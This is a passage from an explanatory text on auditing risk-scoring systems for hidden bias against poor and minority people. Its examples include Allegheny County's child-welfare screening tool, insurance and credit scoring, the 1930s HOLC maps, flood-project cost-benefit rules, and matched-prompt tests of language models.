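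Old cases also make it hard to tell whether such a model improves on current practice. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) points out that the test data come from the same decision system that the model is meant to improve. Rotterdam dealt with this sensibly in a 2017 pilot by investigating both 151 people with high scores and a randomly chosen control group. The city ended or reclaimed benefits in about 40 per cent of the high-scoring cases and 30 per cent of the control group. The model therefore did better than random selection, but about 60 per cent of the high-scoring people were investigated without the city ending or reclaiming their benefits.

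The city planned to train a successor model only on people it had selected at random, so that bias in its earlier selection methods would not carry over. Random selection is a good remedy for selective labels, but it does not correct an overly broad definition of unlawfulness. A model can also fail to find any useful pattern in a random sample, so the city was wrong to claim that a model trained this way is by definition more effective than random selection. Gemeente Rotterdam's answers to questions from the city council quote a news article reporting that the city had called off the new system.

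Courts often assign cases to judges almost at random, and some judges are more lenient than others. The lenient judges' records therefore include the behavior of released defendants whom a stricter judge would have held. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2025), in *Building Nondiscriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, used the assignment of bail judges in New York City to correct for the missing outcomes of defendants who were not released. Their algorithms eliminated discrimination between defendants who would behave alike if released, and also predicted misconduct more accurately.

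### Finding out which set-up a system uses

To identify the set-up, an assessor can check whether the training data include people whom officials never selected, such as pedestrians they did not search. If the data leave such people out, the model predicts outcomes among those selected, as Rotterdam's did. The assessor should then ask how officials selected each group and what they knew that the data do not contain.

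If the unselected people are in the data with a label of 0, the assessor should look up someone whom officials selected but who did not have the outcome, such as a pedestrian whom police searched without finding anything. If this person is labelled 1, the model predicts the past decision. If the label is 0, the model predicts whether someone was both selected and found to have the outcome, and it treats everyone whom officials left alone as though they had been checked and cleared. New York's severe-harm model similarly counts a child as unharmed if nobody reports them again within 24 months.

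## Examining the inputs: how poverty and race enter without being named

Builders often try to stop a model from learning about race or income by deleting those columns. This achieves little if the remaining columns predict the deleted ones. Suppose an agency has records on 1,000 families, half of them on low incomes, and has opened neglect cases on 10 per cent of the low-income families and 2 per cent of the others. The records also show that public insurance (Medicaid) paid for the birth of the youngest child in 90 per cent of the low-income families and 10 per cent of the others. Among families with the same income, the chance of a case does not depend on who paid for the birth.

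| Who paid for the birth | Low-income families | Other families | Cases opened | Score without income |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Medicaid | 450 | 50 | 46 | 9.2% |
| Private insurance | 50 | 450 | 14 | 2.8% |

A model that has the income column gives the payer no weight, because the payer adds nothing to what income already predicts. When the builder deletes income, the payer becomes the best remaining indicator of it, and a Medicaid birth adds 6.4 percentage points to the score. The average score is then 8.6 per cent for low-income families and 3.4 per cent for the others, a gap 64 per cent as large as the original. A second, independent column that predicted income equally well would raise that figure to 78 per cent.

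The model has also become less accurate for some families. The 50 better-off families with a Medicaid birth now score over three times as high as the 50 low-income families with private insurance, but their actual rate of opened cases is only a fifth as high.

### The Allegheny Family Screening Tool

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, has used a risk score since August 2016 to help staff decide which calls to its child-welfare hotline to investigate. State law requires an investigation when a caller reports abuse or severe neglect, so the tool covers only the less severe reports, which staff may dismiss. The county Department of Human Services' current web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, describes the score as the likelihood that a child will experience harm within two years. The label used to represent harm is whether a judge orders the child's removal from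 home within two years.

The builders of the first version had more than 800 candidate inputs from records of child welfare, jail, juvenile probation, public benefits and mental-health or addiction treatment. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2019) explains how they cut these to 112. They kept an input if its estimated weight was large enough relative to the uncertainty in the estimate, using cut-offs they called "rather arbitrary". They also warned that the model might omit a strong predictor because it overlapped with others. The model may therefore still have the information that an omitted input would have provided.

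The first version also predicted whether somebody would report the child again, but the county dropped this label in the second version, introduced in late 2018. *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues, 2019) reports that repeated calls could reflect a custody dispute and that racial disparity was widest at the reporting stage. The second version kept 126 of 451 candidate inputs, using LASSO, a method that penalises large weights and sets many to exactly zero. It learned only from reports that staff had chosen to investigate, so it has the selective labels described in the previous section.

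The model gives every child on a report a score from 1 to 20, with each score covering 5 per cent of the children in the test data. At a score of 20, about 55 per cent of reports led to a removal within two years. Staff do not see each child's score. They see either the highest score on the report or one of two messages:

- The "high-risk protocol" applies if any child scores 18 or more and at least one is under 16. The software then sets the decision to "investigate", which a supervisor can override.
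- The "low-risk protocol" applies if no child scores above 12 and all are at least 7. The software then sets the decision to "do not investigate", which a supervisor can also override.

The low-risk protocol was stricter at first. When the second version began, it covered only 4 per cent of reports, while the high-risk protocol covered 24 per cent.

### Removing race and benefits from the model

Before launch, the builders tested the tool's first version with and without race as an input. The table compares children in the lowest risk group with those in the highest, whom the county called "mandatory screen-ins".

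| Model | Black share of lowest group | Black share of highest group | AUC for removal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| With race | 15.0% | 56.3% | 0.765 |
| Without race | 19.3% | 51.4% | 0.760 |

Black children made up 37.1 per cent of all children reported in Allegheny County. They made up 56.3 per cent of the highest-scoring group when the model included race and 51.4 per cent when it didn't, so about three-quarters of the excess remained. Some of that may reflect real differences in risk, which these figures can't separate from bias. The county left race out, partly because both versions of the model placed 49 per cent of the cases involving a child's death or near-death in the highest-scoring group. Its Department of Human Services warned that other inputs, such as criminal records, would still carry information about race, and recommended continued monitoring.

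The county later removed its benefits records too, though not to make the model fairer. The first version had used inputs such as the share of the past three years during which a child's household received food stamps. Vaithianathan and colleagues explain that these records had changed over time and no longer matched the data used to build the model. But the second version kept the local poverty rate and added birth records, including whether Medicaid or private insurance had paid for the delivery, much as the invented agency replaced income with the payer. The published list doesn't include weights, so it doesn't show how much of the lost information about poverty the new inputs restored.

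### Families who appear in public records

A county's databases record the people who use its services. A parent who gets treatment for depression through a public programme leaves a record, while one who pays a private therapist usually does not. In the second version, most inputs default to zero when data are missing, although some have a separate marker for missing data. The model may therefore treat the parent with a private therapist as having had no treatment.

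*The Devil is in the Details* reports an audit of the tool by the ACLU and the Human Rights Data Analysis Group. They examined the county's records for 2010 to 2014 and an updated second version of the model. Among people whose other inputs were identical, a record of public mental-health or addiction treatment for the alleged perpetrator raised the score by up to three points. That is enough to move a child from 15 to 18, which is in the high-risk group. A parent who knew this might put off seeking treatment.

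Bruce Noel, who manages the call screeners, acknowledges in the Associated Press' *An Algorithm That Screens for Child Neglect Raises Concerns* (2022) that he expects the families in public records to score higher than white middle-class families, who have less contact with public systems. Some families get no score because the county has only basic details such as their ages and address. This applied to about 10 per cent of reports in April 2017.

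Many of the inputs record whether someone has ever appeared in a database. The audit calculated how many reported households had at least one such "ever in" marker. It counted a household as Black if the records identified any member as Black.

| "Ever in" marker | Black households | Other households |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Public benefits | 97% | 80% |
| County jail | 65% | 40% |
| Juvenile probation | 27% | 9% |

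Nearly all families have the benefits marker, so it mainly distinguishes the few who have never qualified for benefits. These make up 3 per cent of Black households and 20 per cent of other households. The county had already dropped its benefits records from the version that the auditors tested, so the first row describes the available data, not that version's scores. The jail marker counts any time in the county jail, whatever the charge and whether or not the person was convicted.

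The auditors then retrained the model without the juvenile-probation data, and the AUC for removal fell from 0.739 to 0.737, or about two fewer correctly ranked pairs of children in every 1,000. Leaving out all the "ever in" markers instead had the same effect. The ACLU argues that including such inputs is a policy choice, because a model without them predicts almost as well.

The argument is sound, but removing the "ever in" markers also had only a modest benefit. Among reports naming at least five people, the full model recommended investigating 47.4 per cent of those involving Black households and 30 per cent of the others. Removing the markers narrowed this gap from 17.4 to 15.6 percentage points. Other inputs carry much of the same information, which would explain why both accuracy and the racial gap changed so little.

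### One score for the whole household

The way the tool combines siblings' scores widened the gap further. In the test data, 15 per cent of children score between 18 and 20. If siblings' scores were unrelated, 39 per cent of families with three children would have at least one child in that range (1 − 0.85³). The real figure is lower because siblings share many inputs, but a family with three children is still more likely to have a high score than a single child is.

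The audit found that individual children's scores were distributed similarly across races, except at scores of 1 and 20. But under the household rule, 33 per cent of Black households counted as high risk, compared with 20 per cent of other households. Black households also scored higher on average than other households with the same number of children, so family size does not explain the difference.

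The auditors give the example of a family with children aged 5, 10 and 15, who score 5, 10 and 18. The call concerns the youngest, yet the whole family falls under the high-risk protocol. The county has reason to consider the siblings, because staff must assess every child on a report and the choice of which child to record as the victim is somewhat arbitrary. But it could consider them by showing staff all three scores.

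### Why the county uses these records

Staff had to consult the same databases before the tool existed. They had limited time and no rule for weighing what they found, so a screener could count a father's criminal record against one family and ignore it for another. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019) reports that screeners had dismissed a quarter of the children the model would have marked for investigation, and had investigated 48 per cent of the lowest-risk cases, only 1 per cent of which led to a removal. This is a good argument for using a model, because removing a record from the inputs doesn't stop a screener from reading it. In a 2024 review of the research, the department also credits the tool with narrowing racial gaps in investigations.

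The county denies that using services always counts against a family. In the first version, receiving benefits lowered the score for 45 per cent of families, compared with similar families who did not receive them, and raised it or made no difference for the other 55 per cent. The county also says that its label is reasonably independent of the agency, because a judge decides on removal after hearing lawyers for the parents, the child and the county. But the judge sees only the families the agency brings to court, so its staff's earlier decisions still affect which families can receive the label.

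The best evidence that the score measures danger comes from hospital records. Vaithianathan and colleagues compared children with high-risk reports to other reported children. The table gives the high-risk children's odds of a later hospital visit relative to the others. The builders included cancer as a check, since a score that measures maltreatment should not predict cancer.

| Reason for visit | All children | Black children | Other children |
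| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any injury | 1.73 | 1.41 | 1.89 |
| Injury from abuse | 1.46 | 1.23 | 1.60 |
| Cancer | 1.23 | 0.90 | 1.68 |

The score predicts injuries, though less well for Black children. The builders concluded that the score was not strongly related to cancer because the result for all children was not statistically significant. But among children who were not Black, the relation to cancer was significant and about as strong as the relation to abuse. The score may therefore partly reflect how ill these children were or how often their families used this hospital. The injury results are encouraging, but they don't show which inputs are responsible.

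The ACLU asked the county for comment twice in early 2023 and had received none when it published the audit.

### When dropping an input improves the score

The audit judged each group of inputs by its effect on how well the model predicted removal. If removal is a biased label, an input can improve predictions of removal while worsening predictions of actual harm. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues, whose arrest example appeared earlier, prove a formula that shows when this happens.

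Let Y be the target, Y′ the label, X the inputs already in the model and Z the extra input. The larger model's score is S = E[Y′ | X, Z]. Adding Z changes the average squared error against the target by

E[Var(S | X)] − 2E[Cov(S, Y | X)].

The first term measures how far the new input spreads out the scores of people who are alike on the old inputs. It can't be negative, so it never reduces the error. The second term reduces the error if the scores move in the same direction as the truth.

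Suppose that, among people who are otherwise alike, a "yes" on a yes-or-no input raises the recorded rate by d and the true rate by t. By the formula, using the input reduces the error only if t is more than half of d. An input that points in the right direction can therefore increase the error if the recorded difference is more than twice the true one.

For example, suppose two equally large groups of families have the same history of reports. Judges remove children from 12 per cent of the families with a birth paid for by Medicaid and 6 per cent of those with a birth paid for by private insurance, but the true rates of serious harm are 7 and 5 per cent. If the model uses the payer, it scores the groups at 12 and 6 per cent. These scores are wrong by 5 points and 1 point, so the average squared error is (25 + 1)/2 = 13. If the model leaves the payer out, it scores everyone at 9 per cent.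 The errors are then 2 and 4 points and the average is (4 + 16)/2 = 10, so the model is more accurate without the payer. If the true rates were 8 and 4 per cent, the average would be 10 with the payer and 13 without it, and the builder should include it.

Such exaggeration can arise when officials watch some families more closely than others, as police watch some neighbourhoods more closely in the arrest example. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues also tested the result on hospital data. The model without past costs and demographics selected more patients who were seriously ill and more Black patients, however many places were available.

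Fewer inputs are not always better, because extra information generally helps if the label differs from the target only by random errors unrelated to the inputs. The rule about half of d concerns squared error, so an agency that only ranks families may get a different answer. The main difficulty is that nobody knows t. In Allegheny, the builders could retrain the model leaving out one group of inputs at a time and compare how well the versions predict hospital injuries. The audit's 0.002 fall in AUC doesn't show whether dropping inputs helps, because that AUC measures only how well the model predicts removal.

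### Keep, drop, let expire or replace

An input is worth keeping if it describes the danger itself and the records are unlikely to exaggerate it. The second version added the allegations in the current call, such as a physical altercation or a caregiver's drug use, which screeners had long relied on. Past reports are harder to judge. The county keeps them because they predict removal even when investigators did not substantiate them, but a mistaken or malicious call then counts against the family. Race should stay in the test data even if the model doesn't use it, because without it nobody could have compared the two versions by race.

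Juvenile probation is a good candidate for dropping, since it is three times as common among Black households and adds almost nothing to accuracy. When it was removed, the share of families with a probation record who were labelled high risk fell by over 10 per cent. A builder should drop related columns together and then check who ranks highest, because the model may shift weight to the remaining columns. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues advise particular caution with inputs that have no obvious direct connection to the risk. However, a dropped input might have helped to identify a few children in real danger, even if average accuracy hardly changes.

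Letting an input expire is a compromise for records that matter when they are recent. The tool already counts reports within periods such as the past 90 or 365 days, and months in jail within the past one, two or three years. But an "ever in" marker treats a parent's night in jail twenty years ago the same as one last month. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services explains that state law requires officials to delete unfounded child-welfare reports after one year and 120 days, but lets them keep founded ones for at least five years.

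Wildeman (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, examined transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. When caseworkers disagreed with a score, they often said the algorithm put too much emphasis on historical data and had too little information about the family's situation. A builder can decide when a record should expire by testing how long it keeps predicting harm, though a record of serious violence may need to count for longer than a missed appointment.

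Replacing an input makes sense when the information is relevant but the column measures it badly. One allegation in the second version is "Unwilling or Unable to Provide Care", which has the same fault as New York's input about basic needs. Separate columns for "unwilling" and "unable" would correct it. The county has also considered adding data from private insurers to reduce the gap in treatment records, according to the Associated Press. This would make the records of richer and poorer families more comparable, but it would also put more families' medical histories into a child-welfare database. Splitting the allegation would not add medical histories, although staff would need to record the two answers for several years before a model could learn from them.

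## Scoring places instead of people

The second version of Allegheny's model uses the local poverty rate as an input, so a family's score depends partly on how many of its neighbours are poor. Other systems rank whole areas instead of individuals, as Charles Booth did with London's streets and as some police forces do to decide where to send patrols. A less visible method combines a person's own record with the average for the area, and the average counts for more when the record is short.

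### Filling in a short record with the area's average

Suppose an insurer wants to predict the chance that a driver will make a claim next year. It knows how often the driver has claimed over n years, and how often drivers in the same area claim. A common way to combine the two is

score = w × (own rate) + (1 − w) × (area rate), where w = n/(n + k).

The constant k is the number of years after which a driver's own record counts as much as the area's rate. If k is 8, a two-year record has a weight w of 2/10, or 0.2. A driver who has gone two years without a claim then scores 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 per cent in an area where 4 per cent of drivers claim each year, and 9.6 per cent in an area where 12 per cent claim. The driver in the second area would need a total of 22 years without a claim to get down to 3.2 per cent (12 × 8/30).

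Insurers have a reason to do this, because two clean years are weak evidence that a driver is careful. Many careless drivers have them too. The best k is the random variance in a driver's claims from year to year divided by the real variance between drivers in the area. If k = 8 is right for the 12 per cent area, the real variance is 0.12 × 0.88/9, or about 0.012. That is also the average squared error from giving every driver the area's rate. The error is 0.047 with the two-year records alone and 0.009 with the combined score.

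Under the usual assumptions behind the formula, the combined score is also calibrated, so 9.6 per cent of the drivers with two clean years in that area will claim in the next year. But these drivers include both careful ones and careless ones who have been lucky. A careful driver whose chance of a claim is 4 per cent gets a score more than double that, while a driver with the same chance in the other area gets a score slightly too low. The errors cancel out within each area, so an assessor who compares predicted and actual claims area by area will find nothing wrong.

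Any error in the area's rate also carries through the formula into each household's score. The two invented child-welfare districts had equal rates of neglect, but their recorded rates were 1.0 and 2.96 per cent. With the same k, a household with two clean years would score 0.8 per cent in the first district and 2.4 per cent in the second.

### Thin credit files

A thin file is a credit report with few loans or few years of history. In *How Costly is Noise?*, Blattner and Nelson (2021) used the credit reports of 50 million Americans to test how well VantageScore 3.0, a common credit score, predicts default. To get around selective labels, they checked whether mortgage applicants, including rejected ones, fell at least 90 days behind on other debts such as car loans and credit cards.

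The score's AUC was 7 per cent lower for applicants from ethnic minorities than for other applicants, and 9 per cent lower for the poorest quarter than for everyone else. Thin files were one cause. The AUC was 0.72 for people with one or two accounts and 0.85 for people with 10 to 14, and minorities were about twice as likely to have only one or two.

Blattner and Nelson tried training separate models for each group and giving the groups equal influence in training, but neither did much to narrow the gap in AUC between groups. Thin files, past defaults and a narrow range of loans accounted for about half the gap. Most of the rest arose because first defaults were harder to predict among people who were poor or from a minority. The researchers suggest that these people may have less stable incomes.

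To see how much this matters, they built a mathematical model of a mortgage lender. The lender combines the credit score with its other information and the average risk of the applicant's group, giving more weight to the more precise sources. If each year of a person's record is equally informative, the weighting reduces to the n/(n + k) formula, with the group in place of the area. A noisy score can harm good applicants even if it is right on average, because the lender then relies more on the group's average risk.

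Blattner and Nelson estimate that the standard deviation of the noise in the score is 2.2 times as large for minority applicants as for others. Lenders approved about 35 per cent of minority applicants and over 50 per cent of the others. In a simulation where the scores were equally precise for both groups, the approval rate for minority applicants rose by 8 percentage points, which closed about half the gap. Nearly half of the increase came from lenders approving good risks they had previously refused.

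For low-income applicants, however, approvals rose by only 0.8 points, partly because more precise scores also showed that some applicants lenders had been approving were bad risks. The estimate for this group is less certain because the researchers' method for identifying borrowers on the edge of approval worked less well for it. Noise may therefore explain much of the racial gap in approvals but little of the gap between richer and poorer applicants.

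### Postcode prices for car insurance

British insurers charge drivers different prices depending on where they live. Citizens Advice, a charity, compared eight postcodes and found that people paid at least £280 a year more in those with a high proportion of people of colour, according to its 2022 statement on Wired-Gov. Everyone in those postcodes pays the higher price, whatever their ethnicity. BBC Verify later requested thousands of quotes for identical drivers at different addresses. Motor Finance Online reports that the quotes were a third higher in some areas with the largest minority populations, even where accident and crime levels were similar.

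The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British insurers, then examined 6.1 million real policies. *Motor Insurance Pricing and Local Area Ethnicity in England and Wales*, a December 2025 FCA report by staff members Barakov, Barrett and colleagues, estimates what people would pay in an entirely white area with the same expected claims, age groups, types of policy and urban or rural setting.

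| Place | Minority share of residents | Average premium | Estimate for an all-white area | Unexplained difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ipswich | 6% | £356 | £352 | £4 |
| Bradford | 21% | £543 | £530 | £13 |
| Brixton | 35% | £635 | £613 | £22 |
| Luton | 43% | £627 | £599 | £28 |

Before these adjustments, the difference for Luton was almost £300. Barakov and colleagues conclude that expected claims and the other factors explain most of it. They suggest that the remaining £28 could come from operating costs, unmeasured risks, or an extra charge for uncertainty where insurers have little data.

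The result makes it unlikely that insurers add a large charge in minority areas on top of their own predictions. But "expected claims" are those predictions, which already take the area into account, so adjusting for them removes any effect of pulling a driver's score towards the local average. The BBC's test includes that effect because it changes only the address.

Barakov and colleagues also compared the predictions with claims actually paid. The difference was similar across most areas, which suggests that insurers do not greatly overestimate the claims of minority areas as a whole. However, 53 per cent of the paid-claim figures were missing or zero, so the researchers could not repeat their main analysis with them. Comparing area averages also can't show whether a careful driver in Luton pays too much.

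Some of the price difference between identical drivers in different areas is probably justified, because a place can cause claims. A careful driver who moves to a street with more traffic and theft is more likely to be in a collision or have their car stolen. An area average is harder to defend when the outcome depends mainly on the person's own conduct, or when the average only reflects the neighbours' poverty.

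The FCA study examined ethnicity, not income. Barrow Cadbury Trust's *Driving Change* (2025) puts the extra cost of car insurance for low-income households at up to £300 a year or more, rising to almost £400 for those who also have to pay monthly.

### The American mortgage maps of the 1930s

The Home Owners' Loan Corporation (HOLC) was a federal agency that refinanced over a million American mortgages during the Depression. From 1935 its staff also mapped more than 200 cities and graded each neighbourhood's lending risk, from A (green) to D (red). Many people think these maps are the source of the word "redlining", which means denying people credit because of where they live.

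Local property agents and lenders advised on the grades. They considered the age and condition of the houses, transport, parks, and the residents' economic status, race and ethnicity. *The HOLC Maps* (Fishback, LaVoice and colleagues, 2023) reports that the forms included a question about the "infiltration" of Black or foreign families. In the large northern cities studied, over 95 per cent of Black homeowners lived in D areas, but 92 per cent of the homeowners in those areas were white. The D areas had the poorest residents and the cheapest houses.

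In *The Effects of the 1930s HOLC "Redlining" Maps*, Aaronson, Hartley and Mazumder (2017) tested whether the grades affected what happened later by comparing people who lived within a few blocks of each other on opposite sides of a boundary in 149 cities. Many of these places had differed before HOLC mapped them, so the researchers also compared neighbouring places that had similar differences but no HOLC line between them. They also checked lines that seemed arbitrary, such as those drawn only to close off a shape on the map.

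They found that places with the lower grade later had lower house prices, rents and home ownership rates. From 1950 to 1980, the maps could account for 40 per cent of the gap in house prices between C and D neighbourhoods and about half the gap between B and C. Almost no Black people had lived in the B or C areas before the maps, so a low grade seems to have hurt white areas too. Many of the effects faded after 1970, when new laws restricted discrimination in lending.

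One objection is that the agents may simply have been good at predicting which neighbourhoods would decline. To address this, Aaronson and colleagues compared cities just above and just below 40,000 people, the minimum size for HOLC to map a city. The larger cities did worse on home ownership, house prices and rents, which the agents' skill at comparing neighbourhoods would not explain. This evidence applies only to small cities.

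Fishback and colleagues argue that the maps mostly recorded inequality that already existed. In 1930, before HOLC drew any maps, houses on the D side of a future boundary were already 9 per cent cheaper than those on the C side. Most Black families lived deep inside areas that met the criteria for a D grade, so moving the boundaries would have changed few of their grades. Fishback and colleagues do not deny that the agents were racist, but they calculate that racial bias in drawing the maps explains at most 4 to 20 per cent of the concentration of Black households in D areas. In their view, earlier discrimination in jobs, schools and housing had already produced the conditions that the agents graded, which is an example of historical bias.

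They also doubt that the maps had much influence, because HOLC kept them confidential and had nearly finished lending before it made them. Another agency, the Federal Housing Administration (FHA), insured mortgages and had its own maps. The Chicago Fed's *Revisiting How Two Federal Housing Agencies Propagated Redlining in the 1930s* (2022) summarises a study by Fishback and three other economists of over 16,000 loans in three cities, which found that the FHA largely excluded Black borrowers and inner-city neighbourhoods from the start and changed its practices little after HOLC drew its maps. In Baltimore, the FHA insured loans to only 25 Black households between 1935 and 1940, whereas HOLC had made hundreds of loans to Black borrowers.

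Historians still disagree about who saw the HOLC maps. Reaves, Newton and colleagues (2026) present evidence that HOLC's parent body shared them with private lenders. Neighbourhoods declined along HOLC's boundaries. If few lenders had seen the maps, this pattern would be hard to explain unless the FHA or private lenders drew similar boundaries.

In *Mapping Out Institutional Discrimination*, Hynsjö and Perdoni (2024) trained a random forest to predict HOLC grades from census data. It gave the correct grade to more than 90 per cent of neighbourhoods that were not in its training data. They then used it to grade neighbourhoods in cities that were too small for HOLC to map. Until the early 1980s, neighbourhoods that HOLC had graded D had lower property values than those that only the model had graded D, but they found no effect today. Their results suggest that the grades both reflected existing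 conditions and made them worse, so a score can do further harm to a place even if it describes the place accurately.

### Ranking flood projects by the property they save

Governments also rank places when choosing which to protect from floods. The US Army Corps of Engineers, which builds many of the country's levees, compares a project's cost with the damage it would prevent. Environmental Defense Fund's *Equity and Benefit Cost Analysis Post Workshop Summary* (2023) traces strict requirements for such comparisons to the Flood Control Act of 1936. The Corps counts avoided property losses as a benefit, and analysts often give every dollar of benefit the same weight, whoever receives it.

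Suppose a $10 million levee lasts 50 years, protects 500 homes and prevents damage averaging 1 per cent of the homes' value each year. Analysts apply a discount rate, which gives less weight to benefits in later years. The table shows the ratio of benefits to costs at two discount rates the federal government has used.

| | Homes worth $400,000 | Homes worth $100,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Damage prevented per year | $2 million | $0.5 million |
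| Ratio at a 3.1% discount rate | 5.0 | 1.3 |
| Ratio at a 7% discount rate | 2.8 | 0.7 |

Both levees protect the same number of families from the same floods, but the richer district's always ranks higher. If a project needs a benefit-cost ratio of at least 1, the higher discount rate disqualifies only the poorer district's levee.

If the target is the dollar value of damage, property value is a suitable label, and choosing the highest ratio prevents the most damage for the money. But if the target is harm to people, property value creates label bias, as cost did in the hospital's care programme. A family without savings may suffer more from losing a cheap house than a rich family from losing an expensive one. The Environmental Defense Fund adds that property values reflect past inequality in lending, jobs and wealth. If a low mortgage grade reduced a district's house prices, for example,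 it would also have reduced the calculated benefit of a levee there.

Officials have known about the problem for decades. In 1996 the GAO, Congress's audit office, reported in *Federal Flood Control Funding for Rural Areas* that Corps, state and local officials consistently said rural areas struggled to get funds because they generally lacked the economic base to reach the required ratio, and some could not afford their share of the costs. According to Planetizen, ProPublica's reporters found in 2018 that the Corps's calculations favoured expensive property over less affluent communities.

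The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which funds projects to reduce disaster damage, tried to make its test easier to pass. According to the Association of State Floodplain Managers, FEMA lowered the discount rate from 7 to 3.1 per cent and introduced distributional weights, which can make a dollar of benefit count for more when it goes to poorer people. In the example, a weight of 2 would raise the poorer district's ratio at the 7 per cent rate from 0.7 to 1.4. Any choice of weights is a value judgment, including counting every dollar equally.

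In April 2025 the White House budget director, Russell Vought, revoked the 2023 federal guidance behind the lower rate and reinstated the 1992 version, in a memo titled *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94*. FEMA returned to the 7 per cent rate, including for projects it had not yet approved, as the association explains in *FEMA Rolls Back BCA Rates for Mitigation Projects* (2025). FEMA considers a project cost-effective if its benefit-cost ratio is at least 1.0, according to the agency's *Benefit-Cost Analysis* page.

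In December 2024 the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers issued new procedures for evaluating water projects, which were still in the Code of Federal Regulations in June 2026. But in August 2025 the Corps paused the final studies of projects that relied heavily on nonstructural measures, which include raising or buying out homes instead of building levees. The Congressional Research Service's *Army Corps Provisions in Water Resources Development Act of 2026* (2026) describes two bills that would support such measures. The House bill calls for the Corps to consider them equally with structures such as levees, and the Senate bill would protect the Corps's committee on nonstructural measures from closure. Neither had become law by September 2026. Local sponsors still normally pay half the cost of a study and the full cost of running and maintaining most flood defences, so a poor district can lose a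 project even when the benefit-cost ratio is high enough.

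## Checking what text-trained models have absorbed about poor people and places

The models described so far learned from tables of past cases, so an assessor could ask who filled in each column. A language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, learns mostly from books, news and web pages. It can rate a family or a district without any record of what happened to them. An agency might use one to read case notes, rank applicants, or label another model's training data. In each case, judgements about poor people that are common in the language model's training text could affect the result.

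### How predicting words can teach a judgement

Suppose the training text contains 1,000 sentences that begin "He was out of work because he was", and the next word is "lazy" in 60 of them and "unlucky" in 20. For each word, training penalises the model by −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the word that came next. If the model only had to predict whether the next word is "lazy", its average penalty would be lowest, at 0.227, with a probability of 6 per cent, which is the share of the sentences that say "lazy". The penalty would be 0.254 with a probability of 2 per cent and 0.267 with 15 per cent. The best scores in the first lookup table were likewise the frequencies in the label column.

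This calculation depends on who wrote about the men and how often other people copied those sentences, not on whether any of the men were lazy. Dugdale's readers, for instance, learned about the Jukes from him and not from the family.

Some of the text is openly hostile. *Tackling Social Bias against the Poor* (2025) presents the first labelled dataset of aporophobia, or hostility to poor people, on social networks. Direct hostility was most common in North America, at about 35 per cent of tweets, while European posts more often reported hostile acts. The dataset does not measure what models have learned from such text.

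Developers train a language model further after this stage, often by having people rate its answers. Raters can easily penalise an answer that calls poor people lazy, but they are unlikely to notice that the model marks an application slightly lower when the applicant lives in a hostel, because each mark looks reasonable by itself. So this training can remove the open statement while the association still affects the model's choices.

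### Testing with matched prompts

For this reason, asking a model directly about poor people is a weak test. A better test is to give the model two versions of the same text that differ only in one marker, such as income, housing, dialect or district, and compare the answers.

Suppose an agency wants a language model to read notes about children's accidents and decide whether the parent was at fault. A tester takes 200 notes and writes two versions of each, one where the family owns its home and one where it lives in public housing.

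| | Public housing: at fault | Public housing: not at fault |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Owns home: at fault | 36 | 4 |
| Owns home: not at fault | 20 | 140 |

The model assigned blame to 20 per cent of the parents who owned their homes (40 of 200) and 28 per cent of those in public housing (56 of 200). Housing made no difference in 176 of the 200 pairs. In the other 24, the model assigned blame to only the parent in public housing 20 times and to only the homeowner 4 times. If housing had no effect, a split at least this uneven would occur about once in 650 tests.

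Language models can also give different answers to the same prompt, so the tester should run each version several times. If the model has to choose between two people, the tester should show each pair in both orders. In one experiment with a GPT-5 model, described below, the model chose the patient listed first 76.6 per cent of the time. If a tester had always listed the poorer patient first, the model would have seemed to strongly prefer poor patients even if it had no such preference.

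The marker must also be irrelevant to the question. Housing has no bearing on who was to blame for an accident that the note fully describes, but before discharging a patient, a hospital has good reason to ask whether they have somewhere to go. People who know the work should decide whether the marker is relevant before they see the model's answers.

### Medical advice by income and housing

*Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models* (Omar, Soffer and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to 500 invented emergency cases. Each case had 24 versions, one with no social information and 23 that added a label such as "low-income", "unhoused" or "Black". Nine models, including GPT-4o, answered four questions about each version, giving 432,000 answers.

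The largest differences concerned mental health. GPT-4o was 73.3 per cent more likely to recommend a mental-health assessment for an unhoused patient than for the same patient with no label. In one case, involving a 40-year-old who had vomiting and diarrhoea and seemed weak, at least five of the nine models recommended an assessment if the patient was labelled unemployed or unhoused, but not if the patient had no label. The models treated homelessness itself almost as a symptom. Homeless people do have higher rates of depression, but two doctors saw no clinical reason for an assessment in this case.

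Income had a much smaller effect on testing. Combined, the models recommended advanced tests such as CT scans more often for high-income patients and less often for low-income patients. The increase for high-income patients was 7.4 per cent in one model and 3.5 per cent in another. Labels also had little effect on how urgent the models rated a case.

The comparison with an unlabelled patient has a weakness, because mentioning a trait at all may suggest that it matters. In four of the five example cases that the researchers published, the label "heterosexual" also led most of the models to recommend a mental-health assessment. Some of the effect of "unhoused" could likewise come from mentioning housing at all, so a tester should also include the opposite label, such as "has a stable home".

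The team later expanded the study to 1,000 cases and 32 patient backgrounds. Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025) reports the same pattern for scans across more than 1.7 million answers. *Sociodemographic Bias in Large Language Model–Assisted Gastroenterology* tested ten models on bowel complaints. The odds that the models recommended a mental-health assessment were 1.49 times as high for low-income patients, and 1.48 times as high for unemployed patients, as for the control group. Chinese models also show the pattern. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* tested three and found that income and insurance status were among the main sources of bias, though the effects varied with the model and the task.

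### Dialect as a marker

A person's way of writing can suggest class as well as race. In *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) paired 2,019 tweets in African American English with translations into standard American English. They put each version into a sentence such as "A person who says … tends to be" and compared the probabilities of possible next words. For example, if "lazy" has a probability of 3 per cent after the African American English version and 2 per cent after the standard one, the model associates the word more with African American English.

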